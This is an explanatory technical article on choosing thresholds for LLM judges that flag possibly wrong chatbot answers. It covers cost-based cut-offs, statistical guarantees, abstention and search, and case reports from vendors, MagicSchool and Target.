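This method needs human-scored answers for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. It also can't find a reliable judge when all ten share a false belief. But the predictions of reliability may be useful on their own, because they tended to be lower on answers where the panel's score was wrong. A system could withhold a verdict when the prediction is low.

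### Changing the judge, the prompt or the scale

Yang and colleagues found that replacing a judge with a newer or larger model rarely produced a reliable improvement. They compared each judge with the next one up in its family on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. When two other models were included, a different judge ranked first on each of the three datasets of paired responses.

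The choice of judge seems to matter less when the prompt includes a reference answer. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used Qwen3-32B to mark answers against references. On a sample of 300 answers, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's on 92.8% and GPT-5.2's on 91.8%. Human reviewers agreed with Qwen3-32B on 92.7% of the same sample. According to the published counts, Qwen3-32B passed 7 of the 95 wrong answers and failed 15 of the 205 correct ones.

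Changing the prompt can make a judge more reliable on one dimension and less reliable on another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), when researchers told a judge to act as an expert, its agreement with dietitians about accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, but its agreement with mental-health experts about clarity fell from 70% to 40%. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared judges with people on 20 datasets and found no consistent improvement from asking the judge to reason step by step. Both studies used older models, but Yang and colleagues still found differences between prompts in 2026. Stronger judges were less sensitive to changes in the prompt and the rating scale.

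A threshold is therefore valid only for the judge, prompt and scale it was set with, and a developer who changes any of these has to check the threshold again on labelled answers.

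## How to set the warning threshold

The right threshold depends on the judge's accuracy and the harm of each kind of mistake. A false alarm wastes some of the customer's time and lowers their trust in a correct reply, while a miss leaves them relying on a wrong one. Once a developer has put even rough numbers on these two harms, they can calculate the threshold with simple arithmetic.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

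Let $q$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Assume for now that a warning on a wrong answer prevents all the harm. Showing a warning then has an expected cost of $(1-q)F$, because it does harm only if the answer is correct. Staying silent has an expected cost of $qM$. The warning is cheaper when

$$(1-q)F < qM, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

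If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm ($M = 9F$), the system should warn about any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The warning is worth showing even though most answers near that cut-off are correct. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule and a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

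In practice, warnings don't always work. Let $e$ be the probability that a warning leads the user to catch the error. A wrong answer with a warning then has an expected cost of $(1-e)M$, and the system should warn when

$$(1-q)F + q(1-e)M < qM, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{F}{F+eM}.$$

With $M = 9F$ and $e = 0.3$, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 2.7), or about 27%. Under this rule, a developer who learns that users ignore most warnings should show fewer of them, not more, because each warning prevents less harm while a false alarm does as much harm as before. If warnings never help, the cut-off is 100% and the system should show none. Estimating $e$ requires experiments with users.

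If the judge's score is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, $q$ is one minus the score, so a 10% cut-off means a threshold of 0.9 and a 27% cut-off means 0.73. Raw scores are rarely calibrated. For scores that rank answers well but aren't true probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the equivalent cut-off by experiment. For a 10% cut-off, the developer uses labelled answers to find the score at which 10% of answers are wrong. If a quarter of the answers scored 0.9 are wrong, the threshold has to be higher than 0.9.

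A developer can easily count the same loss twice by entering a miss as a loss of $M$ and a correct warning as a gain of $M$ for preventing that loss. The two outcomes then differ by $2M$, although the customer's real loss is only $M$. With $M = 9F$, this mistake lowers the cut-off from 10% to about 5%. Elkan found a similar error in a published table of costs for bank loans and advises measuring every outcome from the same starting point, such as the customer's position before the decision.

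The cost of a miss also varies between questions. Suppose a false alarm costs a customer the equivalent of $1 in time, $e$ is 0.3, and a customer who wrongly believes the limit is 60 days loses the price of the item. The cut-off is then 1/(1 + 6), or 14%, for a $20 jumper and 1/(1 + 150), or 0.7%, for a $500 sofa. A single threshold will be too strict for one question or too lenient for the other.

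### The same judge at different base rates

Take a judge that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what it does with 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 8 of 107 (7%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 40 of 135 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
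| 20% | 160 | 80 | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

If 1% of answers are wrong, 13 out of 14 warnings appear on correct answers. At a 20% error rate, two out of three warnings are right, but an answer without a warning is also much more likely to be wrong than at 1%.

Under the cost rule, whether these warnings are worth having depends on the base rate. With $M = 9F$ and $e = 0.3$, a system without warnings at a 5% base rate has 50 misses, which cost $450F$. With warnings, the 95 false alarms cost $95F$, the 10 misses cost $90F$, and the 40 flagged errors still cost $252F$ because users catch only 30% of them. The total is $437F$, only slightly less than without warnings. At a 1% base rate, warnings raise the cost from $90F$ to about $167F$. At 20%, they cut it from $1{,}800F$ to $1{,}448F$.

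A quick way to get the same result is to compare the warnings' precision with the cut-off. If the precision is higher, the warnings do more good than harm overall. With a cut-off of 27%, a precision of 30% is just enough, and 7% is far too low. But a precision above the cut-off doesn't mean the threshold is the best one, because precision is an average over all the answers below the threshold. Answers just below it are less likely to be wrong than the average flagged answer. The best threshold is where these borderline answers have a 27% chance of being wrong, so the overall precision will be higher than 27%.

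When the base rate changes, a recalibrated score becomes out of date. Elkan proves a formula for updating it, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the old and new base rates, and $q$ and $q'$ are the old and new probabilities that an answer is wrong. Suppose the shop installs a better first model and the base rate falls from 20% to 5%. An answer that had a 30% chance of being wrong now has about an 8% chance, so with a cut-off of 10% it should no longer get a warning.

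The formula assumes that wrong answers and correct answers each keep the same distribution of scores as before. That is doubtful after an upgrade, because the new model has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder for the judge to detect.

Base rates and costs affect the best decision only through a single ratio (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). If warnings always work, that ratio for a warning system is $bM/((1-b)F)$, where $b$ is the base rate of wrong answers, $M$ is the cost of a miss and $F$ is the cost of a false alarm. Halving the odds of a wrong answer, for example from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, therefore has the same effect on the best threshold as halving the cost of a miss.

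### Other ways to choose a threshold

Many developers pick the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, reaches a target recall or flags a fixed share of answers, without ever estimating costs. To see how these choices differ, suppose a well-calibrated judge sorts 1,000 answers into four groups.

| Group | Answers | Chance of being wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60% | 12 |
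| B | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| C | 100 | 14% | 14 |
| D | 800 | 1% | 8 |

Each rule flags the most suspicious groups first and stops at a different point. The cost rows assume $M = 9F$.

| Rule | Groups flagged | Flags | Wrong answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | A, B | 100 | 28 of 50 |
| Recall of at least 80% | A, B, C | 200 | 42 of 50 |
| Recall of at least 90% | all | 1,000 | 50 of 50 |
| Flag at most 10% of answers | A, B | 100 | 28 of 50 |
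| Lowest cost, warnings always work | A, B, C | 200 | 42 of 50 |
| Lowest cost, warnings work 30% of the time | A | 20 | 12 of 50 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{wrong answers flagged}}{\text{all flags} + \text{all wrong answers}}$$

Flagging groups A and B gives the highest F1, 56/150 or 0.37. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated probabilities the best cut-off for F1 is half of the highest F1 the system can reach. In the example that is about 19%, between group B's 20% and group C's 14%. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 50%, however harmful false alarms are.

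The cut-off that maximises F1 depends on the other answers in the batch, and doesn't account for how much harm a missed error or a needless warning does. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive, which here means unreliable. Maximising F1 means flagging that item if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others have a probability of 0.5. In a shop's assistant, whether a reply about returns carried a warning would then depend on what other customers had asked that week.

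Maximizing F1 also fails badly when the judge is useless. If every answer gets the same score, the highest F1 comes from flagging everything. At a base rate of 5%, that gives an F1 of about 0.10, compared with 0 for flagging nothing. The cost rule with a 10% cut-off would flag nothing, because every answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong.

Fixing the recall means setting the threshold to catch a given share of errors, however many false alarms that produces. This can make sense where a missed error could kill someone. But a slightly higher target can produce many more false alarms. In the example, raising the target from 80% to 90% means flagging the 800 answers in group D to find the last 8 errors.

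A fixed flag rate suits a team that can check only so many answers a day, say 100. On-screen warnings have no such limit, and a fixed rate flags the same share of answers even if the quality of the first model's answers changes from week to week.

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities and estimates of $F$, $M$ and $e$, which are often little better than guesses. In the example, whether the system should show 200 warnings or 20 depends entirely on the guess about $e$. If a developer shows 200 and users catch only 30% of the flagged errors, the total cost is $495F$, which is more than the $450F$ of having no warnings. It is therefore worth trying a few plausible values before choosing a threshold. The other three rules have the same uncertainty, but it is harder to see because each implies a ratio of costs without stating it.

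### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that does well on labelled answers will often do worse on new ones, because part of its success was luck. Developers who want a firmer guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the answers we show without a warning are wrong", can use statistical methods to get one.

The developer starts with a calibration set, a random sample of real answers that people have labelled right or wrong. Before looking at the labels, the developer lists candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient. A higher threshold is stricter because an answer needs a higher score to avoid a flag.

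For the first candidate, the developer counts the unflagged answers, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. The observed error rate is $w/m$, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound allows for this. It is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing so few errors. Formally, it is the rate $U$ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{w} \binom{m}{k} U^k (1-U)^{m-k} = \delta,$$

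where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of seeing $w$ or fewer errors in $m$ answers if the true error rate is $U$.

Suppose the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of unflagged answers are wrong. If a check of $m$ unflagged answers finds no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^m = 0.05$. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be $0.95^m$, which first falls below 0.05 at 59 answers. The developer therefore needs 59 answers if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are. If the true error rate is 4%, close to the 5% limit, the developer will typically need roughly 1,400.

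If the bound is within the target, the developer moves on to the next, more lenient candidate. At the first failure the search stops, and the last threshold that passed is the one to use. Here is an invented example with 500 labelled answers and a target of 10%:

| Threshold | Unflagged | Wrong among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 8.6% |
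| 0.80 | 240 | 18 | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 28 | 7.0% | 9.5% |

The developer should use 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is well below 10%, but the bound is above 10%, so the search stops there. The developer doesn't test 0.70, although it would pass.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that fails, which is called fixed-sequence testing, keeps the confidence level valid. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too lenient, so trying 100 thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes creates many chances for error. Fixed-sequence testing can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The list has to start with a threshold that leaves enough answers unflagged, because one that leaves only 20 can't pass even if all of them are correct.

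The alternative is to test every candidate threshold against a stricter standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of wrongly accepting a threshold by the number of candidates, so each of 100 candidates gets 0.05%. Showing an error rate of at most 5% then takes 149 error-free answers instead of 59.

There is also a weaker kind of promise that needs fewer labels. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, work with judges that choose between two answers and accept a threshold if

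$$w \le \alpha m - 1,$$

where $m$ now counts the verdicts that the judge gives, $w$ counts the wrong ones and $\alpha$ is the target. For a target of 5%, no errors in 20 verdicts is enough. The catch is that the error rate stays within the target only on average over many calibration sets. In tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, so a good share of the individual thresholds were probably over the limit. A developer has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it was a lucky one.

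The same methods can limit the share of correct answers that get a warning, or the share of wrong answers that don't. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A separate model scored each step, and the system raised an alarm as soon as one score fell below the threshold. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but this didn't guarantee useful warnings, because the share of errors caught depended on the scores. With a false-alarm limit of about 30% on solutions by Mistral-7B, a weak model, scores from a model trained to check maths caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. Scores based on Mistral-7B's own token probabilities caught about half.

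Limiting misses takes more labels, because only wrong answers count towards the miss rate. To show that the system misses at most 5% of errors, a developer needs at least 59 labelled wrong answers, and the system must flag all of them. If 5% of answers are wrong, finding 59 means labelling about 1,180 answers.

### Letting the judge abstain

Besides warning or not warning, a third option is abstention, where the judge gives no verdict. The system can then take another step, such as asking a stronger judge, searching the web or passing the answer to a person.

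The cost rule extends to a further check that costs $C$ and always reveals whether the answer is right. The system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost: show the answer ($qM$), warn ($(1-q)F + q(1-e)M$) or check ($C$). With $M = 9F$, $C = 0.5F$ and warnings that always work, it should show the answer if $q$ is below about 6%, warn if $q$ is above 50%, and check everything in between. If warnings work only 30% of the time, checking is always better than warning. Real checks are less reliable than this example assumes, and having a person check an answer usually costs more than half as much as a false alarm.

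*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines abstention with the upper bound and fixed-sequence testing. Its judges choose the better of two texts, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the choice of most human raters. Each pair goes first to a cheap model, Mistral-7B. If Mistral-7B's confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, which has its own threshold, and then to GPT-4 in the same way. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

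One method measures confidence by simulating a group of raters. The judge gives its verdict several times, usually five, each time after seeing a few examples of a different rater's choices. Confidence is the average probability that these runs give to the winning text. On one set of chatbot answers, this method cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

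The next table shows results for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people. The results come from 1,000 random splits of the data, each using 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds.

| Method | Pairs judged | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
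| Three judges, thresholds set from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows what a careful developer without a statistician might do, and that method missed the target more than half the time. The last method was designed to succeed in at least 90% of divisions, and it did, but it gave no verdict on 44% of pairs.

The conference submission *Trust or Escalate* (2025) adds a test on chatbot conversations that sets the thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and applies them to answers from another. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. At a target of 90%, however, it judged only 32% of pairs, compared with 48% when both sets of answers came from the same chatbots.

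The 40% saving that the paper reports is relative to asking GPT-4 five times about each pair. With five simulated raters, the method cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With a single simulated rater, it cost about two-thirds as much as asking once, and the share of pairs judged dropped only from 63% to 61%.

People also disagreed more with each other on the pairs where the judges abstained, with 82% of raters siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the other pairs. Abstaining this way is sensible for questions of taste, but it can't catch a factual mistake that all the judges make with high confidence.

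### Searching before giving up

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies a set-up much closer to a live warning system. The judge receives one factual question and one answer, without a reference answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Its uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" in its verdict. If the uncertainty is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains.

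Each of the two attempts has its own threshold. The researchers try every pair of values on the calibration set. Among the pairs with an upper bound below the target, they keep the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts.

The study tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions, using half of each set for calibration. The table shows the share of answers that got a verdict when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

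| Questions | From memory, at most 20% wrong verdicts | With search, at most 20% | With search, at most 10% | With search, at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

Search helped a lot at the 20% error target. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, it doubled the accuracy of the judge's verdicts from 44% to 88%. With only 12% of its verdicts wrong, the judge could meet the target without abstaining. But a 20% error rate is high for a warning system, and at a 5% target the judge abstained on almost everything. These judges are small, and a stronger one should do better.

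Some of the gain may not have come from the search results. As a control, the researchers used the same prompt but left the space for results empty. On HotpotQA, the judge then gave verdicts on 57% of answers at the 20% target, compared with 5% under the ordinary prompt and 74% with real results. The researchers write that no control without search got above 7%, which contradicts their table. The empty prompt may have done well because a judge with nothing to support an answer tends to reject it, and rejecting is often right when a small model has answered hard questions from memory. If so, the empty prompt would do much worse in a system where most answers are correct.

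The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers. When answers instead had to match the reference's exact wording, the share of Natural Questions answers that a larger judge could handle at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. Exact wording is too strict a test, since it fails correct answers that use other words, but the size of the drop shows how much the result depends on who or what labels the answers.

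Trying every pair of thresholds creates the problem of repeated testing described earlier. Badshah and colleagues didn't correct for it in their main results, so the 95% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the thresholds they chose, although the average error rates stayed within the targets. They separately report results with a Bonferroni correction. At the 20% target, coverage stayed at 100% on PopQA and fell only to 93% on TriviaQA, but it fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They argue, reasonably, that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers and so don't provide many separate chances to pass by luck. Testing only a short list of thresholds, fixed in advance, would avoid most of the loss in coverage.

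### Wrong verdicts and wrong answers

A customer who sees no warning wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. Badshah and colleagues' guarantee covers the error rate across all the judge's verdicts, both "correct" and "incorrect", which can be very different from the error rate among answers shown without a warning.

If only 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that never flags anything meets a 10% target for its error rate. A judge can also meet that target when half of the answers shown without a warning are wrong. Suppose it calls 800 answers incorrect and 200 correct, and 100 of these 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Its error rate is 10%, but all 100 mistakes could be among the 200 answers it called correct.

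If at most a share $\alpha$ of all verdicts are wrong and a share $\pi$ of all verdicts are "correct", then at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the answers that pass are wrong. In the second example, this bound is 0.10/0.20, or 50%.

Calibrating on the error rate among unflagged answers gives a much tighter limit. The developer leaves an answer unflagged only if the judge labels it correct with enough confidence, whether from memory or after a search. Every other answer gets a warning, including those on which the judge abstains. Then $m$ is the number of unflagged answers in the calibration set, $w$ is the number of those that are wrong, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in the example with 500 answers. The warning should read "we could not check this answer" when the judge abstains and "this answer may be wrong" otherwise, so that the customer knows which case applies.

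Even this guarantee applies only to all unflagged answers taken together. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 unflagged answers are about returns and 18 of those are wrong, while 100 are about warranties and 32 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, as the shop intended, but an unflagged answer about a warranty has a 32% chance of being wrong. The same can happen to people who write in a less common language or have an unusual problem.

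To guarantee a limit on errors for warranty questions, a developer needs labelled answers to warranty questions specifically. A 5% limit requires at least 59 unflagged answers. To cover ten topics at once with 95% confidence, a developer using the Bonferroni correction would need at least 104 unflagged, error-free answers for each topic, or 1,040 in all.

All of these guarantees assume that future questions and answers resemble the calibration set. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), which builds on Jung and colleagues' work, explicitly assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab found that recalibration fitted on one kind of task often failed on another, and there is no reason to expect a threshold to work better. According to Badshah and colleagues, a new first model or a new kind of task calls for a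 fresh calibration, just as a new judge does.

A change in the search results may matter less. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for two of the question sets about three months later, and more than half of the pages in the top three were different. With the old thresholds, the average error rate still stayed within every target, and the share of answers that got a verdict changed by no more than six percentage points. But trivia answers rarely change in three months, so this result may not apply to facts that can change overnight, such as a shop's return policy.

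## Reports from systems in use

Developers who build a judge into a product have to decide when it scores each answer. It can score the answer before the user reads it, in time to show a warning, or afterwards, so that staff can review low-scoring answers.

### Before or after the user reads the answer

Live scoring causes delay because most chatbots display their answers as they generate them, while a judge can only score text that has already been generated. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to handle this in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running language models. By default, Bedrock scans each piece of text before sending it. In the alternative mode, it sends the text immediately and scans it in the background, so the user may read a bad passage before the scan catches it.

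Some checks can't assess a streamed answer until it is complete. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that Bedrock treats an answer as relevant if any one piece of it is relevant. Bedrock therefore can't flag a streamed answer as irrelevant until the last piece has arrived. A warning could then appear under text that the customer has already read.

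Vendors also offer faster checks for live use. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* says its check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* recommends a fast mode for live applications and a slower one for development. The fast mode returns only a yes/no verdict, so the developer has no explanation to include in a warning.

Scoring answers after they are sent adds no delay, and the developer can score a sample instead of every answer. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a team can score a share of live traffic, rerun a fixed set of tests on a schedule, and alert staff when quality drops. Scoring afterwards comes too late for the customer who read the 60-day reply, but it may lead staff to correct the help page before the next customer asks.

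A threshold that works for staff review may be wrong for warnings shown to customers, because a false alarm wastes a minute of an analyst's time but may make a customer stop believing a correct answer.

### What products do with a low score

The main products differ in what they measure and in how much they leave to the developer:

| Check | What it measures | Threshold | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
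| LiteLLM | weighted quality, 0 to 100 | 80 by default | blocks the answer (default) or logs the verdict |
| AWS contextual grounding check | grounding and relevance, scored separately | the developer sets it, from 0 to 0.99 | blocks the answer or only reports the result |
| Microsoft Foundry evaluators | one dimension of quality, 1 to 5 | 3 by default | labels the answer a fail |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | whether the source supports the text | returns yes or no | reports the result and can rewrite the text |
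| Google Cloud grounding check | share of claims that supplied facts support | 0.6 by default, for citations only | returns the score and leaves the rest to the developer |

The Google default isn't a warning threshold. In Google Cloud's software, it controls when the check cites a fact in support of an answer.

The usual options are to block a response or log it. Microsoft's guardrail settings have the closest ready-made feature to a warning, which lets the developer annotate a response instead of blocking it.

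The manuals give no test results for the numbers they recommend. A developer who accepts LiteLLM's 80 or Microsoft's 3 can't tell how many wrong answers it will catch or how many correct ones it will flag. AWS also gives no error rates for 0.7, which it calls "a reasonable starting point" for conversational answers and those that involve reasoning. It advises developers to test on their own data when they change settings. Its launch post sensibly suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing application in finance but gives no number.

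Amazon said its check could cut as much as 75% of hallucinations in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024). This is a seller's best-case figure, and it can't justify a threshold because a filter that blocked every answer would also remove every hallucination.

The same threshold can also flag different responses within one product. Bedrock's grounding check has two versions, Classic and Standard, which can score the same response differently. In the Classic version, anything in the response that is not in the source lowers the score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A friendly remark could therefore bring the score of a correct reply about returns below 0.7.

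Microsoft's option to rewrite unsupported text removes the need for a warning only if the source is right. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service changes the answer to 4.5% without mentioning the date. Someone who asked today would get an old rate and no indication of its age.

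### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. Its LLM judges check samples of live and test answers after the fact and send their flags to analysts, who look for faults in the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to fill the analysts' queue.

Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 of them, or 5.6%. The team had a second language model re-examine every flag, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could be wrong too, so this figure measures disagreement between judges. The number of errors among the 2.36 million unflagged evaluations is unknown.

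In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the share of answers that passed dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the answers hadn't become worse. If that judge had controlled on-screen warnings, the share of answers with a warning would have risen from 3% to 89%.

The team began to run many of the judges up to five times on the same answer and to flag the answer only if every run failed it. The software stops as soon as one run passes the answer, so a good answer usually needs only one call. Answers with mixed verdicts go into a lower-priority record.

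This rule suits a queue that should contain only clear failures, but it can miss errors. If a judge catches a borderline error 80% of the time and its runs are independent, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. In a live system, the rule would also cause the longest delay for the answers that most need a warning, because the software must complete every run before flagging them.

The team also chose a judge for each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many of the criteria for tone, writing and teaching, while GPT-5.4 did best on mathematics and on checking whether a reply was complete and properly formed. A cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, handled one criterion.

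Finally, the team made the rubrics more lenient. Depending on the criterion, a failure now had to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be evident in the response as a whole rather than match one checklist item. For example, under the old rubric for excessive praise, a reply could fail for containing three phrases of praise, even if it also corrected the student's work. A reply now fails only if it has at least five and the praise displaces the teaching.

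The team required a failure to dominate the response for six criteria, such as praise and writing style, but left this requirement out of the accuracy rubric. It would be a mistake there, since one wrong number can make an otherwise correct reply harmful.

### What the changes achieved

The team tested the new set-up by running all 21 judges on 2,482 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to invented, deliberately difficult requests. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, and the team confirmed 24 of them, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges raised 88 flags, and the team confirmed 43 of them, a precision of 48.9%.

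The team audited the old flags with a combination of fixed rules and human assessment, but people checked all 88 new flags by hand. The rules may have dismissed some real failures, but this can't explain much of the improvement. Even if the old judges had found the same 43 failures, their precision would have been only 1.1%.

A breakdown of the 88 flags makes the result less impressive for anyone who wants to warn users about wrong answers. The published rates and the team's comments on them imply these counts:

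| What the judge looked for | Flags | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers | 20 | 0 |
| Malformed answers | 16 | 16 |
| Answers that broke off abruptly | 14 | 14 |
| Mathematical errors | 10 | about 5 |
| The other 17 kinds of failure | 28 | about 8 |

A caption in the paper describes the completeness flags as confirmed failures, which contradicts the first row. The caption must be wrong, because it would bring the confirmed failures in the first three rows to 50, and there were only 43 in total.

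Most of the confirmed failures were therefore malformed or cut-off answers, which readers can often recognise themselves. Of the remaining 58 flags, only 13 were right, a precision of 22%. The factual-accuracy judge flagged one of the 2,482 answers. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so it is unclear whether almost all of them were accurate or the judge missed errors.

Repeated runs seem to have contributed less than the new rubrics. In an early trial with three of the judges, requiring three failed runs instead of one reduced flags by about 40% on average. The reduction would have been much larger if false alarms had been random from run to run, so the judges often repeated the same mistakes. With a new rubric, the reading-level judge went from flagging 11% of answers to none, using only a single run. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the rubric changes, though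 they didn't test each change separately.

To check that the softer judges still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 examples of obvious ones, such as a reply that ignores a student's disclosure of self-harm. The softer judges caught all of them. But the team had dropped every borderline example and every one on which people and language-model judges disagreed, so the set contained only failures that judges could already recognise. Some judges were also tested on very few examples. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

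Recall on real traffic is unknown. The team tuned and evaluated the judges on the same 2,482 answers, so precision on new answers may be lower. Twelve of the 21 judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had written the answers, so they could miss errors that the model can't detect.

The team tried to build five other judges to check whether a response followed every instruction in a conversation, but could not make them precise enough to use. Even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test answers. The team now thinks it should pick the most important instructions and build a separate judge for each. A developer who wants to warn users that an answer "may not meet your request" would probably face the same difficulty.

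### Moving a threshold to another task or judge

Target, the American retailer, uses a judge to check the products its website recommends. The system, described by Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *MOSS*, has run for more than six months. The judge, OpenAI's o3, scores each recommendation from 1 to 10 and sends low scores to staff. For example, it gave a 1 to both nappies and oven cleaner when the website recommended them to someone looking at a pack of flavoured beer.

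Target tested whether a threshold chosen on one kind of item works on another, which many developers assume. The 421 labelled items were recommendations rather than answers to questions, and were of three types: related products, products to buy together and substitutes. The researchers chose the threshold on two of the types, tested it on the third, and repeated this for each type. For o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this procedure selected the same threshold as the full set of labels.

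The result is encouraging, but a scale of ten whole numbers leaves few thresholds to choose from, so a match is fairly easy to get. The researchers also ran this test with the original prompt, not the one Target now uses. The best compromise threshold overall can still perform very differently on each type. With one threshold for all three types, o3's precision was 64% on substitutes and 26% on products to buy together.

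A "threshold of 3" also seems to have two meanings in the published figures. The overall totals fit a rule that flags scores of 1 and 2, while the breakdown by type fits a rule that also flags 3s. Flagging 3s raises false alarms from 43 to 79 and catches only three more bad recommendations. When scores are whole numbers, a developer has to specify whether a score equal to the threshold passes.

The threshold also worked on search results, with an F1 of 0.831, against 0.836 for the best possible threshold on that set. But 40% of those results were bad, which makes high precision much easier to reach than it would be in a system that is usually right.

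The prompt was much harder to transfer. Target had changed the response format and scoring instructions for o3, partly to reduce the number of alerts. When the researchers gave the same prompt to the other judges, their ability to rank bad recommendations below good ones dropped sharply:

| Judge | AUROC, original prompt | AUROC, prompt tuned for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |
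| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |

GPT-5 did barely better than chance with the new prompt, so no threshold could have made its scores useful. The prompt also reduced o3's overall performance, and o3's recall fell from 75% to 58%. Target adopted the prompt anyway because it produced fewer alerts and fewer unreadable responses, and because precision improved on related products, the largest category. Recall for substitutes fell from 63% to 32%.

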